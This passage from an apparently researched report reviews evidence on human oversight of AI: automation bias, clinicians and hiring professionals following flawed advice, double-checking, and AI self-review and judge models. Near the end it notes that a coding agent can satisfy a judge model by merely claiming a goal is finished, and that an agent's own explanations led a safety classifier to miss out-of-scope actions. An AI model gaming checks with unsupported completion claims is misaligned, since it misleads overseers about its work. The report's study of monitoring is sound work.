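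A short formula shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *u* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *v* the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. The accuracy of the two together is:

Accuracy = a + (1 − a) × u − a × v

The person improves the result only if *u* is more than *a* / (1 − *a*) times *v*. If the AI is 73 percent accurate, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and if it is 99 percent accurate, more than 99 times as likely. In the bird task, the AI was wrong 27 percent of the time and people raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. In the hotel task, they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

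A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the AI improves. For agents, however, this is true only if all mistakes are equally serious. In the earlier worked example, reviewing all 1,000 actions lowers the share of correct outcomes from 99.8 to about 90 percent because of false alarms, but it can still be worthwhile if the harmful actions are serious enough. The meta-analysis mostly measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, so it can't show whether a company should review actions that are rarely harmful but could be disastrous. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and regard outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone as the most demanding form of success.

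The finding about the relative strengths of people and the classifier is more useful for deciding what to ask people. Anthropic's classifier was far better than people at recognising dangerous commands, but most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had consented to. Users know better than any classifier what they meant to allow, so their overrides are more likely to help in judging consent than in judging whether a command is dangerous.

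### Results with newer models

Much of this evidence is about older technology. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate the most advanced language models and mostly tested systems that sort items into categories. The problem may also have been fading, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

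The latest figures don't support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The two analyses' margins of error overlap, so the difference between them isn't good evidence that the losses have grown.

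The agents that extracted the data may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now well behind the best. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

In the new data, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, which could help in designing agent oversight. The 2024 analysis contained only three experiments of this kind, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer result is only a correlation, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

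### Doctors who ignore good advice and follow bad advice

In medicine, people sometimes trust AI too little as well as too much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial, doctors diagnosed written cases either with a language model available or with only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, reports that the model alone scored 92 percent.

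*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes research in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same patient. Agreement between two readings is weaker evidence that they are correct when both rely on much of the same information.

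A smaller trial tested how wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left the recommendations unchanged for the other half.

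Doctors given the unchanged advice averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given the advice with planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

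The trial is good evidence that wrong advice led to worse diagnoses than right advice did. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also had no group without the course, so the course may have helped without being enough.

AI can make reviewers much more accurate even if it sometimes misleads them. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without AI to 96.4 percent with it, although almost half of the remaining mistakes came from automation bias. Making doctors more suspicious of all advice would raise both *u* and *v* in the formula, but they need a larger gap between the two.

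### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

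The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or played a game about repaying a loan. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had added more numbers or repaid more money. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

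The researchers told participants in the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. These participants followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, and participants using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

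However, even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret these results as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

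Singapore's IMDA suggests using override rates to audit oversight, but these rates can mislead auditors, as this study illustrates. Participants rejected almost half of the AI's clear recommendations, so an auditor looking at override rates would not suspect rubber-stamping. Yet the AI still made their choices more discriminatory, because they did not aim their overrides at its bias. To notice this, an auditor would have to compare outcomes for men and women, or for Germans and Italians.

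The experiment simplified real hiring. Participants earned only a few euros and didn't have to defend their choices to a rejected applicant or a court, and adding up numbers is a narrow measure of a good employee. But follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest that a real workplace could add other pressures, since the interviewees put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the same research service, concludes that individual oversight is not enough and recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

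Public officials also seem to rely on AI selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which officials who deal directly with the public trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. If an AI system wrongly flags a benefit claim that an official already finds suspicious, the official's review is unlikely to protect the claimant. People who supervise agents could have the same weakness, since they have no reason to open the record when a wrong result matches their expectations.

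### Loss of skill after using AI

Bainbridge argued that people lose the skills they need to take over from a machine, but did not measure the loss. In a Polish study published in 2025, researchers tried to measure it among doctors performing colonoscopies, in which they examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI from before and after hospitals introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen.

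Sánchez reports on 1,443 examinations that the 19 doctors performed without AI assistance. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the examinations done before AI highlighting was introduced and 22.4 percent of those done after. The fall could mean that the doctors had come to depend on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it.

However, the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have been busier, or something else may have changed at the hospitals in the same period. Sánchez describes the result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right for a single before-and-after comparison.

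A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a related measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis.

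| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, adenomas | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norwegian trial, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' rate was higher after the AI period than before it, but adjusting for which doctor did each examination almost eliminates the difference. For experienced doctors, the odds of a finding after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall corresponds to odds of about 0.73 times the earlier level, just outside that range. The Norwegian trial therefore provides some evidence against a loss of that size, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

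The Norwegian design also has weaknesses. All the doctors went through the three periods in the same order, and three of the seven inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, which could hide a loss of skill. In a small retrospective study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better.

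Whether some loss of skill is acceptable depends on how often people have to work without the AI. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, so a hospital where the AI was always available could still detect more adenomas even if its doctors lost some skill. People who supervise agents may be at greater risk of losing skill, because a programmer whose agent writes the code may stop practising altogether, whereas a doctor using AI still carries out the whole examination.

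### Which remedies have worked

Telling people about automation bias helps them avoid one kind of error, which is following an aid's wrong directions. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka gave 144 students different instructions. One group was told that they could check the aid's directions against the instruments, and another that they must. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the three groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the aid's six wrong directions, respectively.

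The explanation of the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, and it required only a little extra training. It had no effect on omission errors, and the students who received it still followed 43 percent of the wrong directions. The order to check made no statistically reliable difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each direction or having a second crew member. The benefit from the explanation gives limited support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The other results suggest that only adding "please verify" to every screen would probably do little.

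Small changes in the effort required of reviewers can matter more than such reminders. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' emissions reports. Some only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to type in the right ones. Those who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor whether the AI was right or wrong in the first three tables made a meaningful difference.

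Corrections help improve an AI system, but this result suggests asking for them after the reviewer has rejected the output, or asking someone else. The result is also relevant to the written reasons that IMDA suggests for high-risk decisions, because a company that required reasons only for rejections would make it easier to approve than to reject.

In the same experiment, people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A company could consider this when choosing reviewers, although sceptics might do less well with a more reliable system, where more of their mistakes would be unnecessary rejections.

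Better information may also help. BrainFacts reports that people evaluating job candidates were less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they saw ratings on several factors instead of one overall score. Reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, people gained more from AI when it gave them. Neither analysis can show whether the explanations themselves caused an improvement, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

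Another common proposal is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree more with an AI system when they see its answer first, but they don't say how large the effect is. Independent answers can be valuable. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combining human and AI diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases gave more accurate results than either produced alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. Combining diagnoses differs from letting a doctor revise a diagnosis after seeing the AI's, and it requires the doctor to diagnose every case in full.

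For most agent tasks, doing the work first would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A person could instead write down a few expectations beforehand, such as how many duplicate records there should be or which actions the job should need. In Yan's experiment, participants often approved actions they had earlier ruled out, which suggests that writing down expectations would not be enough by itself. Showing people their earlier answer next to the request would take little effort and be easy to test.

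## Studies of adding a second human checker

If one reviewer misses too many errors, an obvious remedy is to add another. The EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. Researchers have studied whether a second checker helps in simulated cockpits, on hospital wards and in breast cancer screening. These studies did not involve face recognition, so they are evidence for or against the two-person rule only by analogy.

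### Two people watching the same screen

In Skitka's simulator experiment, 144 students used a fallible computer aid under different instructions. Forty-eight worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

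The second person made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error. Across pairs and individuals, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directions. Skitka doesn't give separate averages for pairs and individuals, but a rough calculation from the overall average suggests that pairs who checked independently would have missed about one and a half fewer events than individuals. An experiment of this size would usually detect a difference of about one event, so it would probably have detected that benefit, but it could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an event.

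The result has several possible explanations, which the cockpit experiment can't separate. Both students relied on the same aid, so a missing announcement could mislead both. The co-pilot was busy with arithmetic, and a co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to get the pilot to press the button. People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

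NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots and also found automation bias in two-person crews. The study had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it shows that a second pilot doesn't eliminate the bias, but not whether one reduces it. In the published article on the crew research, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick conclude that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the student data support, because a difference could exist even though the study didn't find one.

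Two engineers watching the same dashboard of an agent's activity would be in a similar position to these crews. The AI Act's rule differs because it requires each person to verify the match separately, which the crews never did.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have more experience with second checks than almost any other workplace, and many require two nurses to verify the patient, drug and dose before giving a high-risk medicine. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found too little evidence to support or refute the practice. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues found 13 relevant studies. They rated only three as good quality, and none measured harm to patients.

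Some results were encouraging. In a Finnish hospital where observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses, the odds of an error were 56 percent lower when two nurses had checked the dose. In a simulation, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Nurses who had to double-check caught the wrong dose 33 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those checking alone, and the wrong drug 100 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent. But the nurses who double-checked were giving insulin and the others a sedative, so nurses may have been more careful with insulin.

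The largest trial covered about 129,000 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. Recorded errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two, or about 1,160 extra checks for each error prevented. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the trial's researchers doubted such a small effect mattered clinically. However, they counted some types of error only from voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors, so the true number of checks per error prevented could be much lower.

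Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, provide the most useful evidence because they recorded how nurses carried out each check. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The researchers distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other. For example, a nurse who holds up a syringe and says "five millilitres, as prescribed" primes her colleague. In an independent check, the colleague works out the dose from the prescription before hearing the answer.

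Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1.0 percent), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 percent), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231. An auditor looking for two signatures would probably have been satisfied, but almost none of the checks had the independence that makes a second check valuable in theory.

Where policy required a double check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error than doses that didn't (odds ratio 0.89, 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The interval is wide because few doses went without a check, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, since it included only 36 of them where they were mandatory.

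The results were better when nurses chose to double-check. They did so for 416 of the 1,577 doses where policy left it up to them, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Nurses may have asked for help when unsure, and their colleagues may have looked harder because they had a real question to answer. But careful nurses may also ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes, which would produce the same result even if the checks did nothing.

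Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The time required helps explain why checks become primed. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which drew on interviews and observations on children's wards, reports that nurses lacked the time and colleagues for independent checks and often considered them superfluous. One said of a repeated dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The two-signature requirement remained because managers wanted it, and nurses found the quickest way to meet it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten checks, lists similar barriers, including interruptions, crowded workplaces and a belief that the risk is low.

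Later writers have sometimes treated this evidence as proof that double-checking fails. For example, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites Koyama and colleagues as showing that it is not effective, although they mainly found a lack of good studies. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, objects to this reading in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* and defends using independent checks judiciously.

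Judicious double-checking usually means checking only the most dangerous drugs. An Italian survey of 89 neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that checked all drugs. This seems to count against selective checking, but units with no double check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything, which suggests that the checks don't explain the difference. Units that select high-alert drugs for checking may also be better at noticing and recording errors.

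### Seeing the first reader's verdict

Breast cancer screening is a better test of independent review, because each radiologist can examine the whole mammogram. In Europe, two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and Stinton, 2018) analysed more than 800,000 mammograms from England and found that a second reader led to more cancers being detected and fewer women being recalled for more tests.

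A second reader can improve both because, when the two readers disagree, a third reader or a group makes the decision, which is called arbitration. The second reader can spot a cancer that the first missed, and arbitration can overrule a false alarm. The analysis probably overstates the benefit of double reading, because it compared the final decisions with what would have happened if only the first reader's verdict had counted. A radiologist who knew that nobody else would look might read more carefully.

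English clinics also differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's verdict. Records of 1.1 million women show that seeing it influenced second readers only when the first reader wanted a recall. Among women attending for the first time, second readers agreed with a recall an estimated 74.7 percent of the time if they could see the verdict and 69.8 percent if they could not. When the first reader had found nothing suspicious, the second recalled about 2.3 percent of women in either case.

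Clinics recalled 39.6 women per 1,000 when the verdict was hidden and 41.6 when it was visible, and found about the same number of cancers either way. Hiding the verdict therefore mainly reduced false alarms. Most clinics used only one arrangement, so other differences between clinics could explain part of this result, but the few that used both showed a similar pattern for recalls.

Researchers in the Netherlands found a larger effect on missed cancers. Screening caught 83 percent of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76 percent when the second reader could see the first verdict. Independence may have mattered more there because the clinics in that comparison recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed, so one reader's independent suspicion was enough to lead to more tests, whereas arbitration can dismiss it.

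These results suggest that software for reviewing an AI agent's work should hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has recorded one, which is easy to implement. At least one reviewer should also start from the underlying records, not the agent's summary.

### The MASAI trial

If two readings are better than one but radiologists are scarce, a clinic could save the second reading for the scans that need it most. Swedish researchers tested this in MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. They randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, to ordinary double reading or to a procedure using AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it worked:

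1. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the total.
3. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the instructions were to turn the marks on only at the end of the reading.
4. Radiologists made the final decision and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

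The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings after a scan that did not lead to a diagnosis. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
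| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Catch rate for cancers (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with practically the same number of false alarms. Some of the additional cancers may never have caused harm, so interval cancers are a more cautious measure. These were 12 percent less common with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent less common to 18 percent more common. AI-supported screening met the trial's preset standard of being at most 20 percent worse on this measure, but the trial does not establish that AI reduces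 interval cancers.

The result also does not show that second readings are useless, because the researchers removed most of them and gave the remaining readers AI support at the same time. No group had one radiologist working without AI. The result therefore supports replacing most second readings with this AI system, but not dropping them without a replacement. It also comes from one Swedish region, one AI product and one make of scanner. Evidence from another health service should follow, as England started a trial at 30 sites in November 2026. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes it as the largest of its kind.

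Radiologists used their own judgment. They had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the AI's highest-risk group, about 1 percent of all scans, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent of these women. Recalling all of them would have sharply increased false alarms.

Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores to help them miss fewer cancers among high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms among low-risk ones. Similar scores for agents' requests could help with the low-prevalence effect, because a reviewer who knows that a request is among an agent's riskiest might demand less evidence before refusing it. But a mistakenly low score could also reassure a reviewer about a dangerous action, and the experiments on scoring agents' actions suggest that such rankings are much less dependable than the one in MASAI.

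### When a second person is worth the effort

The AI Act's two-person rule has some of the features that make double reading work. Two officers can each compare the face in the camera footage with the photograph in the database, and either can prevent a wrongful arrest by objecting. But both start from the same match suggested by the system, and a false match will often show two people who look alike. Both officers could then make the same mistake, even if they work independently.

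The hospital evidence suggests that the larger danger is a second officer who signs because the first one has. An authority could reduce this risk by recording each officer's verdict before either sees the other's. It could also plant known false matches and measure how many the second officer rejects after the first has accepted them. If the second officer rejects almost none, the rule adds little besides paperwork.

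For most checks on agents, a company also has to consider how else it could use the second person's time. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues on approval requests allows a rough comparison. Reviewers with the plainest interface each caught 45 percent of unsafe requests. If two of them made independent errors and either could refuse a request, together they would catch about 70 percent of unsafe requests and stop about 16 percent of safe ones, in about 33 seconds of combined time. One reviewer with the fullest interface caught 76 percent and stopped 14 percent of safe requests, also in about 33 seconds. These differences are too small to show which arrangement is better, but the calculation favors the pair by assuming complete independence, which nurses almost never achieved. Giving one reviewer better information therefore seems the safer choice when that reviewer currently sees very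 little.

A second reviewer makes more sense once the first is well informed and the remaining errors could do serious harm, such as before an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records. The second reviewer needs enough time to reach a separate judgement, and disagreements need to go to someone who can resolve them. Requiring two signatures on every routine action would leave little time for separate judgement or for resolving disagreements. MASAI suggests that a company that has tested its risk ranking would do better to assign one reviewer to most items and two to the small share most likely to be harmful.

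## Experiments on AI systems checking AI work

An AI system can check work faster than a person can, and it does not get tired. Because each review costs little, it could be worthwhile even if the checker catches only a modest share of errors, provided it does not add many of its own. Researchers have tested three designs: an AI system reviewing its own output, a separate model judging it, and several agents checking one another. Official guidance supports all three. Singapore's framework and the six cyber security agencies recommend having agents check other agents, and IMDA also suggests prompting an agent to reflect on whether its plan follows the user's instructions.

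### Self-review without new information

Early results for self-review were poor. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer questions, criticise their own answers and answer again, with no new information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one round and to 89 percent after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its answers, but it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

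Newer models do better on average at revising their own answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that revision raised their combined scores on every benchmark. The most consistent gains came on logic puzzles, where a model can easily check a proposed solution against the stated conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76 to 94 percent on these without changing any right answers to wrong ones. But on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 35 to 34.5 percent. It corrected 12.75 percent of all its answers but changed 13.25 percent from right to wrong, which was more than a third of the answers it had originally got right.

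Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found similarly mixed results for 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also compared five wordings of the revision request on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and forceful requests to change answers lowered it more.

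A model can be fairly good at reviewing its own answers and still end up with fewer right ones. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35 percent) and changed only 159 of its 2,921 right answers to wrong ones (5 percent). Because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones, it ended up with 37 fewer right answers.

Suppose an agent reviews all 1,000 of its answers. It corrects 35 percent of the wrong ones and makes 5 percent of the right ones wrong, rates close to Llama's.

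| Right answers before review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 140 | 30 | 710 |
| 800 | 70 | 40 | 830 |
| 900 | 35 | 45 | 890 |
| 980 | 7 | 49 | 938 |

Self-review does harm once the agent is more than 87.5 percent accurate, by the same arithmetic that applies to people who override AI advice.

These rates will change as models improve. A better model may change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger model did, though all of these models are now old.

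Some of the reported gains may also come from formatting. Benchmark software marks an answer wrong if it can't find it in the text, so a model can raise its score by restating the same answer more clearly. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated this effect from real changes in content, and most of the large apparent gains disappeared, though most of the models it tested were small. Formatting could also explain part of one of Zhang's largest gains, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17 to 43 percent on school maths, because 17 percent is suspiciously low for such easy problems.

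*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families. Each model had to choose the best of several designs for a computer system using a simulator. The researchers had altered the simulator so that it sometimes recommended the wrong design, and sometimes gave inaccurate predictions but still recommended the right one. When asked to review its choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong ones and changed 10 right ones to wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong, a net gain of only two. Models sometimes identified the simulator's flaw and still chose the wrong design. Self-review therefore remains unreliable in some recent models, and a company would have to test it on its own model and task.

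### What outside evidence changes

Running a test gives a model information that it did not have when it wrote the answer. If a program should return zero but returns 50, the model can revise that program and leave the ones that passed unchanged. The error message may also help it find the fault.

Huang and colleagues measured the largest benefit such evidence could bring by using the correct answers to let a model revise only its wrong answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent instead of falling sharply. This result is too optimistic for real work, where nobody has the correct answers. A model that learns its multiple-choice answer is wrong can also guess again from fewer options.

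*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for a check that is less than perfect. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong at first, *c* the share of those that the check flags, and *s* the share of flagged wrong answers that the model then repairs. Let *f* be the share of right answers that the check flags by mistake, and *b* the share of those that the model then spoils. The new error rate is:

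New error rate = e × (1 − c × s) + (1 − e) × f × b

Suppose the agent that gave 900 right answers out of 1,000 now revises only answers that fail a test. The test flags 80 of the 100 wrong answers, and the agent repairs 35 percent of them, or 28. The test also wrongly flags 2 percent of the right answers, or 18, and the agent spoils half of those by acting on the test result. It ends with 919 right answers, compared with 890 when it reviewed everything unaided. The agent is no better at repairing mistakes than before, and it is ten times as likely to spoil a right answer that it revises, but it does better overall because it revises only 98 answers.

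Knowing that an answer is wrong may not be enough to fix it. According to the chemistry paper, a model that never learned an obscure fact will rarely get the answer right when told to try again, so the check has to supply the fact as well. Even detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a correction. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark in which models use software tools under complex constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 percent of its errors after detailed feedback, and OpenAI's older o3 corrected 19 percent.

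The evidence also has to be accurate. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, all the models performed close to chance without a simulator, and all but one were nearly perfect with an accurate one. With the flawed simulator, most fell well short of near-perfect accuracy.

Companies can measure how well an agent checks its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) proposes independently testing an agent's first complete solution and comparing the result with the agent's own verdict. This distinguishes agents that miss their errors from agents that notice them but can't fix them. The two problems need different remedies.

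### A separate model as judge

A separate judge can only be as good as the information it receives. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a feature that uses another model to decide whether the coding agent has reached its goal. The judge cannot run commands or open files, and it sees only what the agent has put into the conversation. If the goal is for a set of tests to pass, the agent has to run them, and the judge can read the results. But the agent can satisfy the judge on a goal like "finish the project" just by saying that it has finished.

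The classifier that approves Claude Code's actions sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. When Anthropic included these, the classifier missed more actions that went beyond the user's request, perhaps because the agent's own account influenced the verdict. Withholding the user's messages too gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Reviewers seem to need test results to judge finished work and the user's own words to judge permission, but the agent's opinion of itself helps little with either.

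A judge also helps more if its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from picking wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, with 349 models answering questions that had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

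Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and size.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions wrongly, and a judge that works out its own answers gets 50 of them wrong too. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 50, the judge approves 30 wrong answers, compared with about 17 if they agreed at random. Kim and colleagues found this kind of effect when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

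The 60 percent figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often a second model misses the first one's errors. Random guessing is also a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error. Even so, the results give a company little reason to assume that a second model's errors will be independent of the first's.

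A newer measure also counts the questions that only one model gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. In four example pairs answering difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2 to 47 percent. A company could use a shared seeded test to find out whether its two models complement each other or largely duplicate each other's judgments.

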